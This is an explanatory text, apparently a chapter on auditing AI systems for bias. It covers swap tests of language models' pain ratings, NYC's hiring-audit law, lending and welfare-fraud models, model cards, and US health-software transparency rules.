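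In equivalence tests on the clinicians' cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids was weaker, since the researchers could not rule out a gap of ten percentage points for nine of the 238 differences in how often models offered them. Six differences remained significant after correction within a single configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance and call it exploratory.

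Testing only one name per group can easily mislead. When only names signalled identity, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker. Ratings for the other groups were 0.13 points higher than for Greg Baker but only 0.01 points higher than for Todd Walsh. An audit with Greg Baker as its only white male name might have reported a bias against white men.

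The 2026 findings on pain do not overturn the *Nature Medicine* study, because Young and Matthews tested newer models on one kind of decision and varied only race and sex. Several of the largest effects in the 2025 study involved housing, income and sexuality. Young and Matthews also cite a triage audit that found harmful changes in priority when patients had a history of homelessness, psychiatric illness or substance use, but not when they differed in race, language or insurance. A hospital that tested its model only for race and sex could therefore miss the patient groups most affected by the model's bias.

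Even a well-designed swap test cannot detect unfairness caused by differences in patients' notes, because it gives the model the same notes for every patient. Real notes may be shorter or less sympathetic for some groups, and may contain less accurate readings. A model could pass every swap test and still fail more of B's patients because it receives worse information about them. In most tests, the model also chooses from a fixed list, which makes its answers easy to compare but leaves out much of what the hospital's staff would read. Young and Matthews saved the models' written explanations but did not analyse them.

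The hospital also has to test the exact model and settings it will use. For the same white male patients, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across the models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often when its step-by-step reasoning was switched on.

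## Running a bias audit and testing the repair

The hospital's alert catches 60% of the seriously ill patients in group B, well short of the 75% minimum. The hospital does not yet know why, or whether a repair would work on the ward. A *bias audit* is a structured test of whether a system treats or serves groups differently, with a report of the result. For the alert, it would have seven steps:

1. Fix the scope. The auditor writes down the version of the alert, the wards, the groups, the measure and the limit before seeing any results. Otherwise it is tempting to choose the wards where the alert does well.
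2. Secure access to the alert's outputs, the patients' data, the model and the staff.
3. Test each group and calculate the margins of error.
4. Trace the cause by comparing the ill patients the alert missed with those it caught. If the missed patients often had oximeter readings above their blood test results, the readings are probably at fault.
5. Report the results, including the groups that were too small to test and anything the auditor could not examine.
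6. Repair the alert.
7. Retest it in use, on new patients, because a repair that works on old records may work only on those records.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by people who carry out such audits, requires a review of governance and risk before the statistical test. Without that review, an auditor could run a precise test for the wrong harm.

### Access and independence

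The auditor's conclusions depend on what the hospital and the developer let them see:

| Access to | What the auditor can learn | What the auditor still cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | How often the alert flags each group, if patients' groups are known | Whether the flags were correct |
| Outputs and patients' data | Missed cases and false alarms in each group | Why they happened, or how many illnesses nobody recorded |
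| The model | Which inputs contribute to the gap, and whether another version would do better | What nurses do when the alert goes off |
| Staff | Why the developer chose the target, and whether nurses trust the alert | How common a problem is, unless records confirm what staff recall |

An outside auditor often has only the first kind of access, and sometimes less. Ragnedda and Ruiu want public bodies' contracts with suppliers to guarantee access to documentation, change logs, incident reports and independent testing. The best time to ask for these terms is before signing, because the supplier still wants the sale.

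An auditor's independence depends on who chooses and pays them. An auditor who relies on a developer for future work has a reason to be lenient. Some of the best evidence comes from environmental regulation. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully than auditors hired by factories in the usual way, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

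Few AI audits work like this. A more common safeguard is a contract that stops the audited company from blocking publication, but the company can still decide which auditors get access.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor, chosen by the employer, has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

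The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one to get the *impact ratio*. The law sets no pass mark for this ratio and does not require anyone to check whether the tool picks good workers.

When a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argued that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply and 500 from each score above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 150 of them come from the first group, the second group's chance of an interview is a third of the first's.

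The rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers confirmed audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or shops.

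The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers judge this for themselves, so two companies could use the same software and only one might need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers coined the term *null compliance* for this situation, where outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is not covered by it.

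Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, which probably makes hiring tools look better than they are. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a poor ratio, because it is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day.

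The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Some concerned the auditors' independence. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

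The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential problems, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It said it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because the department relies mainly on complaints and rejected candidates rarely know that software screened them out.

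### How a tool can pass while disparities remain

Better enforcement would not fix the way these audits combine results. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications that the hiring company pymetrics had scored between 2018 and 2022. Candidates played online games, and a model for each position either recommended them or did not. The contract barred pymetrics from editing or vetoing the research.

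Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers then tested each position separately, in line with American guidelines on employment discrimination. In 10.6% of the positions with enough Black applicants to test, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the disparity was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. About a quarter of all applications from Black candidates went to those positions.

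Bana illustrated how this happens with warehouse and finance jobs in an interview for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026). Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for each job. For the warehouse, the model recommends 50 from the first group and 80 from the second. For finance, it recommends 60 and 30. Each group gets 110 recommendations from 200 applications, so the ratio of their overall recommendation rates is 1.0, even though the model recommends half as many people from the second group for finance.

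The city's guidance lets a vendor combine data from several employers, and its worked example appears to combine data from every job. The hospital could make the same mistake if it relied on a developer's audit that combined results from 50 hospitals.

The study also supports retesting models once they are in use. Researchers funded by pymetrics had earlier examined seven of its models and found that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. That finding can be correct even if some of the models later produced disparities, because real applicants differ from the people in the training data.

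Bommasani and colleagues had unusually good access, which let them follow applicants across employers. They found that 4% of those who applied for ten positions were recommended for none, more than chance would produce. No single employer could have discovered this from its own records. However, about 60% of applicants had not stated their race, and the researchers could not tell whether the rejected applicants would have done the job well. They also could not say whether a fairer model would have served employers equally well, because they had not seen how pymetrics developed its models.

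### Upstart and the search for a fairer model

The independent monitor of the online lender Upstart was able to investigate that question. In 2020 two campaign groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns that Upstart's use of applicants' education could disadvantage people of colour. The groups and the company agreed to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as monitor. The firm worked with statisticians and published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

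The monitor found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, but it could not rule out that the model combined inputs into one. It also found that the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. Upstart called such disparities an industry-wide challenge that reflects decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

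The monitor then searched for a *less discriminatory alternative*, meaning a different model that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity. Such models can exist because many combinations of inputs predict repayment about equally well but approve different people. The search works roughly as follows:

1. Train many versions of the model with different settings and combinations of inputs.
2. Measure each version's accuracy and its approval rates by group.
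3. Discard versions that lose too much accuracy or fail the lender's ordinary validation.
4. Discard versions that create a significant disparity for another group, make an existing one significantly worse, or predict risk much less accurately for some groups.
5. Choose among the versions that remain.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) focuses on two candidates. The profit figures are based on the assumption that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which the monitor knew was untrue.

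| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for Upstart's lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improves | Reaches at least 0.90 |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, which was as good as the existing model at predicting default alone. But Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended using the method for future updates instead. Upstart adopted most of it but rejected the rule on how much accuracy an alternative could lose.

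The monitor would accept an alternative model if its error score fell within the range that the existing model might plausibly produce, which extended about ten points above the existing model's measured score. Upstart preferred to compare the two models directly and test whether the difference between them was statistically reliable. This is a more precise way to find out which model is more accurate, because both tend to do badly on the same difficult loans. A small difference between them can therefore be real even if each model's score varies a lot between samples.

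A real difference can still be too small to matter. In one experiment, the monitor trained two simplified models on loans made before December 2018. The fairer model's error score was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This result is only suggestive, because the monitor had used some of the later loans when choosing which inputs to remove.

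The monitor's rule also has a weakness, because a range of this kind usually narrows as the test data grow. An alternative could become unacceptable simply because someone tested it on more loans. It would be better to base the limit on losses the lender already tolerates, as Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) notes some lenders do. A lender that keeps using a model until its performance falls by 5% would find it hard to argue that a 5% loss is unacceptable when the purpose is to reduce a disparity.

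Upstart replied that it differs from a traditional bank because it depends on outside investors who care greatly about accuracy. A 3.6% fall in those investors' expected profit is a real cost, and whether they should bear it is not a statistical question. But requiring an alternative model to match the existing one's accuracy would rule out nearly every candidate, because developers optimise the existing model for accuracy. The monitor warned that even an elaborate testing programme could then become "window-dressing". Lenders have also had less legal reason to look for alternatives since the amendment to Regulation B took effect in July 2026.

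### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit applicants at home. The city wanted the model to reduce the number of investigations, raise the share that were justified, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers. The fullest account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, whose journalists obtained the code and worked with the city to test it.

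The city first ran the model on past applications, and experts rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, which was 17.7% for applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% for Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Dutch applicants fared worse by another measure, since 40% of those the model flagged had done nothing to warrant investigation, compared with 33% of the non-Dutch.

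The city repaired the model by *reweighting* its training data so that some examples counted for more than others. It gave extra weight to Western applicants who had warranted investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. The model therefore learned a weaker link between non-Western nationality and suspicion. In tests, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

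From June to August 2023, the city used the repaired model on all incoming applications. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The number of investigations rose, but the share that was justified barely changed. In late November the city announced that it was shelving the project.

Nobody has fully explained the reversal. More than half of the cases in the training data had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants, so the city probably set the threshold too low. That would explain the extra investigations but not why the disparities changed direction. A three-month pilot may also have been too short to rule out chance. Because the model replaced the caseworkers completely, the city had no current human decisions to compare it with. Sending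 a random share of applications to caseworkers would have made that comparison possible.

The investigation also shows the limits of auditing a system without direct access to its data. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, but could not verify them. The city could not reproduce how it had split the data into training and test sets, and some of its new results differed from those it had published.

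### Repairing the hospital's alert

The simplest repair for the hospital's alert is to lower the risk-score threshold for group B. Suppose this raises B's sensitivity to A's 80%. As calculated earlier, the alert would then catch 80 more ill patients but raise 100 more false alarms, and B's false positive rate would be 11.25%.

Nurses would answer 180 more alerts, and 44% of them would be for seriously ill patients. If each false alarm took 15 minutes, nurses would spend 25 hours on the false alarms and find 80 more seriously ill patients. That seems well worth it, unless the extra alarms come at night, when few nurses are on duty, or lead staff to ignore alerts about B's patients.

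The hospital should choose the new threshold using one set of records and test it on later patients, first without showing staff the alerts and then in normal use. If the alert catches 80% of 400 new ill patients in B, the margin of error is about four points, so the bottom of the range is about 76%, just above the minimum.

A lower threshold compensates for poor risk scores but does not correct them. If inaccurate oximeters are causing the poor scores, better measurements would help the alert distinguish ill patients from well ones and could reduce both missed cases and false alarms.

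Using a different threshold for each group may also be illegal. Relman Colfax explains that American credit law, with a few exceptions, bars lenders from using a protected characteristic as an input to a model. A threshold based on race would very probably break the same rule. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests.

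The law is less clear in medicine, where doctors already interpret some test results differently for men and women. Adjustments for race have a worse record. For years, American laboratories used a formula that made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier than those of other patients with the same blood result, which could delay treatment. If a threshold depended on ethnicity, the federal rule on patient care tools would require the hospital to examine that input for discrimination. In Europe, the permission to use sensitive data to correct bias seems a poor fit, because the hospital must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, but applying the threshold would require each new patient's ethnicity. A hospital would need legal advice before using such a threshold, and would still have to decide what to do about emergency patients with no recorded ethnicity.

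It could avoid the problem by lowering the threshold for everyone. This would catch more of A's ill patients too, but if A's false positive rate also rose to 11.25%, there would be 450 more false alarms in that group. If oximeters are the cause, a better option might be a lower threshold for any patient who has not had a blood test to confirm their oxygen level. This targets the source of the error and does not use ethnicity.

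Raising A's threshold until sensitivity was 60% in both groups would also close the gap, but it would miss 160 more ill patients in A and help nobody in B. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in 2023 that many technical methods for fair machine learning do this by default, because they are designed to make groups equal rather than to make anyone better off. They proposed setting minimum standards for each group instead.

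A repair that makes one group worse off is levelling down only if nobody else benefits. When a care programme has a fixed number of places, giving one to a sicker patient means that a healthier patient goes without, but the sicker patient benefits. In fraud investigations, by contrast, wrongly investigating one more person does not automatically benefit anyone. Amsterdam's reweighting tended to raise the scores of Western applicants as well as lower those of non-Western ones, but wrongly investigating another Western applicant helps only if it spares someone else.

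### Whether audits make bad systems look respectable

Ragnedda and Ruiu use the term *bias laundering* for an audit that lends technical authority to an institution's political choice of what to predict. They do not accuse auditors of intending this. New York City's Local Law 144 makes this easy because an employer can publish a good overall impact ratio for a tool that disadvantages Black applicants in particular jobs.

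Amsterdam is also evidence for this charge. The city consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, but it went ahead with the pilot. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, where public bodies describe the algorithms they use, the city listed equal treatment among the pilot's advantages and cited its bias analysis. The city thus used good test results to help justify using the model on real applicants, and the model wrongly flagged some of them for investigation.

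Yet the city also stopped because of what it measured in the pilot. Without those figures, it would have had to weigh its successful earlier tests against the council's objections, and might well have kept the model. Rotterdam told the same journalists that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. The lack of a certificate for those models did not make the people they flagged any safer.

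This criticism is therefore strongest against audits that cannot lead to a system's withdrawal. Amsterdam had recorded what the model was supposed to achieve and could see that it had failed. A New York employer, by contrast, can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. Before retesting its alert, the hospital should decide what result would make it stop using the new threshold and who has the authority to switch it off.

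## Writing records that others can check

If the hospital records its decisions about when to switch off the alert only in meeting minutes, a regulator or a new manager is unlikely to find them. Standard forms help because readers know where each fact should be and can see when one is missing.

### Datasheets and model cards

The two best-known forms, the datasheet and the model card, come from AI researchers. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in *Datasheets for Datasets*, circulated in 2018 and published in 2021. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where even a cheap component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating limits and test results. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a record of a page or two about a trained model, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019).

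| Form | Field | What a reader could learn about the hospital's alert |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Motivation | Who paid for the data and why; records kept for billing may track cost better than illness |
| | Composition | How many patients in group B it includes, and how many patients have no ethnicity code |
| | Collection | Whether oxygen levels came from oximeters or blood tests |
| | Cleaning and labelling | Who counted as seriously ill, and which records the developer discarded |
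| | Uses | Which tasks the data do not suit |
| | Distribution | Whether an auditor can get a copy, and on what terms |
| | Maintenance | Who corrects errors, and whether old versions survive |
| Model card | Model details | Which version this is, who built it and when |
| | Intended use | Whether the developer meant it for children's wards |
| | Factors | Which groups, devices and settings could change its performance |
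| | Metrics | Which measures and thresholds the developer chose, and why |
| | Evaluation data | Whether the test patients resemble the hospital's own |
| | Training data | Which patients the model learned from |
| | Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for overlapping groups |
| | Ethical considerations | Which harms the developer thought about, and what it did |
| | Caveats and recommendations | What nobody has tested yet |

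Mitchell and colleagues included an example card for software that detects toxic comments. An early version of the software tended to misclassify comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did much better. The version number matters because a buyer who knew only the product's name could not tell which result applied to its copy.

Gebru and colleagues hoped that answering a datasheet's questions would make developers think about their data, so they did not want software to fill in datasheets automatically. A 2021 experiment by Karen Boyd gives that hope some support. She gave 23 machine-learning engineers a problem with flawed training data, and those who also had a datasheet were more likely to raise ethical concerns about it. But the study was small, and engineers who notice a problem in an experiment may not delay a product because of it.

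Developers often leave out the sections of a model card that could embarrass them. In a 2024 study, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. About three-quarters had a section on training, but only about one in six covered limitations, and slightly fewer included an evaluation.

### A vague entry and a checkable one

A form with every field filled in can still be useless. Here are two invented records of the same alert:

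| Field | Vague | Checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Latest release | Version 3.2, with one risk threshold for all patients |
| Data | A large and diverse patient population | All 10,000 adults admitted to 12 general wards from January to June 2026. Of these, 1,200 became seriously ill (intensive care, cardiac arrest or death) |
| Date | Tested regularly | Tested on 14 September 2026; next test due by 14 March 2027, or before any new version |
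| Result by group | Performs well for all patients | Caught 640 of 800 ill patients in group A (80%) and 240 of 400 in group B (60%, margin of error five points). False positive rate of 5% in both |
| Known failure | Staff should always use clinical judgement | Misses 40% of ill patients in group B; the hospital's limit is 25%. Suspected cause: oximeters that read too high. Repair still under test |
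| Owner | The digital team | The clinical safety officer, who can switch the alert off |

If an entry on the right were wrong, someone else could show it. An auditor could count the ill patients in group B in the same wards and months, and a nurse could compare the version number with the one on the screen. Nobody could refute "performs well for all patients", because the hospital never defined "well".

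The counts matter as much as the percentages, because a reader can work out the margin of error from "240 of 400", while "60%" alone could come from three patients out of five. If the hospital leaves counts for very small groups out of a public version, it should say where. The same entries can later serve as evidence in an assurance case.

A developer that honestly reports a 40% miss rate may lose a contract to a rival that claims its alert performs well for everyone. This is the main argument for making every developer fill in the same fields. The United States tried this for two years.

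### The American rule on health software

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies the software that holds patients' records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and 96% of hospitals had it in 2021. In January 2024 ONC published a rule, HTI-1, which made transparency about predictive tools a condition of certification.

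The rule listed 31 *source attributes*, or facts that users had to be able to look up. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) contains the legal text, and HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from a health technology association, explains that the facts had to be in plain language and no more than a link away. Developers had until the end of 2024 to comply. The attributes covered:

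- who built and funded the tool, and what it produces
- its purpose, its intended patients and users, and uses to avoid
- the training data, including any use of race, age or other demographic traits as inputs
- what the developer did to make the tool fair
- whether anyone had tested it on outside data, and who
- its accuracy and fairness in those tests
- how the developer would monitor and update it

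Developers also had to analyse and reduce the risks of the predictive tools they supplied, including risks to fairness and safety, and publish a summary of how they did it.

HTI-1 required a result on fairness but did not say which measure to use. The developer of the ward alert could therefore have reported precision, which is 75% in group B and 64% in group A, and left out the missed cases. The developer could also have marked outside testing as unavailable, but even that would have helped a hospital, which could then have asked why nobody else had tested the alert.

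A second rule, HTI-5, removes both the source attributes and the duty to manage risks. Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the rule cuts 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven. The rule, published as ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect 60 days after publication. GAO, Congress's audit office, gives the date as 28 December 2026 in its review, *Department of Health and Human Services*, with three of the rule's amendments following on 1 January.

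### The government's reasons and the reply

ONC says in the final rule that it wants to reduce the burden on developers, give them and healthcare providers more flexibility, and support innovation. It argued against the source attributes in more detail in its December 2025 proposal (Federal Register, 2025). ONC wrote that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at, recorded or changed a source attribute. It had also seen no evidence that the requirement had led any hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on its own patients.

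That evidence is weaker than it seems. The information had been available for less than a year, and a hospital committee that rejected a tool after reading about it would have had little reason to publish its decision. ONC bases its claim that clinicians lack the time or training to use the information on a letter from the EHR Association, which represents the companies that had to provide the information. The claim is still plausible, since a nurse answering an alert at night isn't going to read about the training data of the tool that sent it.

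Most people who commented on the proposal opposed this change, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the final rule. Some replied that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy software, govern its use and investigate when it goes wrong, not clinicians at the bedside. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but still removed the requirement. These commenters have the better argument in principle, since one decision by a purchasing committee affects thousands of patients. Their case would have been stronger, however, if hospitals could have pointed to purchases they had refused.

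Cost was another reason. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the government expects the whole rule, most of which has nothing to do with AI, to save $1.55 billion. That is roughly the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, at a 7% discount rate. When ONC introduced the attributes, it predicted that better choices of sepsis software alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years. By the time of the proposal, it had concluded that such benefits were not appearing, although the requirement had been in force for only one of those ten years.

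Epic, the developer of the sepsis model described earlier, documented a score of 0.76 to 0.83 for how well the model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers at the University of Michigan measured 0.63 in 2021. A hospital can find such a gap only if it has a record of the developer's claim and tests the model itself.

Developers' complaint about uneven treatment was fairer. A company that sold certified record systems had to disclose how its predictive tools worked, while a technology company selling a similar tool separately did not. ONC said it lacked the legal power to treat the two alike, which could justify asking Congress to widen the requirement. ONC also cited a 2025 executive order that told agencies to revisit rules linked to the previous administration's AI policy. The EHR Association (2026) was still studying the final rule on the day it was released,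 but was pleased that ONC had adopted several of the association's recommendations.

By Nonalgorithmic's account, ONC left the safety of algorithms to the FDA and to the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. Many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so only the discrimination rule covers them. HTI-1 made developers disclose which demographic traits a tool uses, which hospitals have to check under the discrimination rule. From 28 December, certification will no longer require developers to disclose those traits, though hospitals will still have to check for them.

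### What a hospital can ask for in a contract

Nothing stops a developer from continuing to supply the information, and a hospital can make it a condition of purchase. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the contract and asking for them again with every update to the model. For the ward alert, the hospital should also ask for:

- the number of ill patients caught and missed in each group, not just one fairness score
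- notice before any change to the model or its threshold
- permission to test the alert on its own patients and share the results
- a right to end the contract or recover its costs if an entry turns out to be false

A large hospital chain can probably get most of this. A small rural hospital with one supplier for all its records may get very little, and it also has the fewest staff to run its own tests of the alert. Small hospitals could buy jointly or agree on standard terms. European law may also help, because a developer that sells the same alert in the EU will have to document much of this from August 2028.

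### What the FDA's public summaries leave out

If a hospital buys an AI tool that the FDA has reviewed, it can read the agency's public summary. Most AI devices reach the American market through *clearance*, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The summaries rarely tell a hospital whether the device works for all its patients:

| Study | Devices | What the public documents contained |
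|---|---|---|
| Eric Wu and colleagues, 2021 | 130 | 17 reported considering performance in demographic subgroups |
| Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024 | 692 | 3.6% reported patients' race or ethnicity; 81.6% did not report their ages |
| John Lin and colleagues, 2025 | 691 | 95.5% had no demographic information |

The last two studies cover nearly the same devices, cleared up to 2023, so neither independently confirms the other. They also measure something more basic than fairness, because a summary that gives the ethnicity of the test patients may not include how well the device worked for each ethnic group.

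A larger study, *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025), scored 1,012 devices for transparency and found an average of 3.3 out of 17. The average rose by less than one point after the FDA and its counterparts in Britain and Canada published principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021. Those principles were voluntary, as is the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, which suggests that makers include a model card in the public summary.

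These studies do not prove that makers failed to test their devices on different groups. Companies send the FDA far more than the agency publishes, and some of the unpublished files may contain a careful breakdown of results by group. But a hospital deciding between two devices cannot see those files, so it has to ask each maker directly.

### Registers of algorithms in Britain and Canada

When an algorithm flags someone's benefit claim, that person usually cannot negotiate a contract or choose another benefits office, so governments have tried publishing records for everyone. Britain introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021. Under the standard, a public body writes a short description of a tool for the general public and a longer one for specialists, covering the tool's purpose, owner, data, risks and role in decisions. In February 2024 the government made the standard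 mandatory for central departments, through policy rather than law. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public.

Departments were slow to comply, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. The National Audit Office had already reported that 32 of the 87 public bodies it surveyed in 2023 were using AI, and the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had listed more than 50 automated tools. These totals are not directly comparable, because some tools fall outside the standard and some bodies use several. The register has since grown, but no one can judge how complete it is without knowing how many systems should be on it.

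The Department for Work and Pensions used machine learning to look for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. An internal analysis from February 2024 found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned of it that December, after the Public Law Project obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. The department said that a human always made the final decision. A department could publish the size of such disparities and still leave out details that would help fraudsters.

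Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment more directly affects the department that completes it. Since 2020, federal departments have had to fill in this questionnaire before using an automated system to make or help make administrative decisions, and then publish the result. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels. Higher levels have stricter requirements for outside review, explanations and senior approval. At levels three and four, a human must make the final decision.

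The department does its own scoring, and a small change in the score can move a system to a different level. A system that scores 55% of the maximum for risk belongs at level three, which starts just above 50%. If the department's answers about its precautions earn at least 80% of the available points, it can reduce the risk score by 15%, to just under 47%. The system then drops to level two, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. Unless someone checks the answers, a department can get this reduction by overstating its precautions.

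Canada also has a shortage of records. In 2024 researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University listed 303 automated tools that federal bodies had used or tried. Departments had published fewer than 20 assessments by then, though many of the tools did not need one because they did not make decisions about individuals. In November 2025 the government published a register of more than 400 AI systems. A journalist or opposition politician can now compare the register with the published assessments and ask about a specific one that is missing.

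### Whether records change decisions

The evidence that records alone improve decisions is weak. Their effect is clearest when someone with power over the system has a reason to read them. Medicare, the American health programme for older people, is testing AI that helps decide in advance whether to pay for treatments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, needed a lawsuit to obtain records of the test. Nonalgorithmic reports that the records show that the agency running Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six suppliers in the first three months. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests and human review raised that to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests the AI had not.

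A record that people read can still mislead them if nobody updates it. If the developer replaces version 3.2 of the alert with version 3.3 and the hospital keeps the old card, staff will have accurate figures for version 3.2 but won't know how often version 3.3 misses ill patients in group B. The simplest protection is to block the update from being installed until the owner has signed a new record with the new version number.

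False entries should also have consequences. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals AI software that summarises patients' notes. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general's investigation found that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain to customers how it calculates such figures. The case was possible because the company had published a number. If it had only called its software highly reliable, the state would have had much less to investigate.

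This gives developers a reason to stay vague, and a penalty for false statements strengthens it. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for giving authorities incorrect information, but a sentence with no version, date or number can hardly be incorrect. The hospital therefore has to treat a missing figure as a failure. If the developer cannot say how many ill patients in group B its alert catches, the hospital should not switch it on for those patients until someone has measured this.

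## Building the assurance case

Once someone has measured how many ill patients in group B the alert catches, the hospital still has to decide what follows from the figure. An *assurance case* connects recorded facts like this one to a decision. Like a safety case, it is a written argument backed by evidence, but its goal can be something other than safety.

English law already requires safety cases for digital tools that influence patient care. According to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, the standard DCB0129 applies to developers and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that adopt their products. A developer can reuse its case with every customer, but each hospital has to write its own about how it will use the product. These cases are usually based on risk, meaning they have to show that the relevant risks have been understood and dealt with.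 *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* contrasts this with compliance, where people assume a technology is safe because it follows certain technical standards.

### The parts of a case

Sabuncuoglu and colleagues divide an assurance case into five parts:

- The *goal* is the claim that the whole case supports, such as "the alert is acceptably safe for each patient group".
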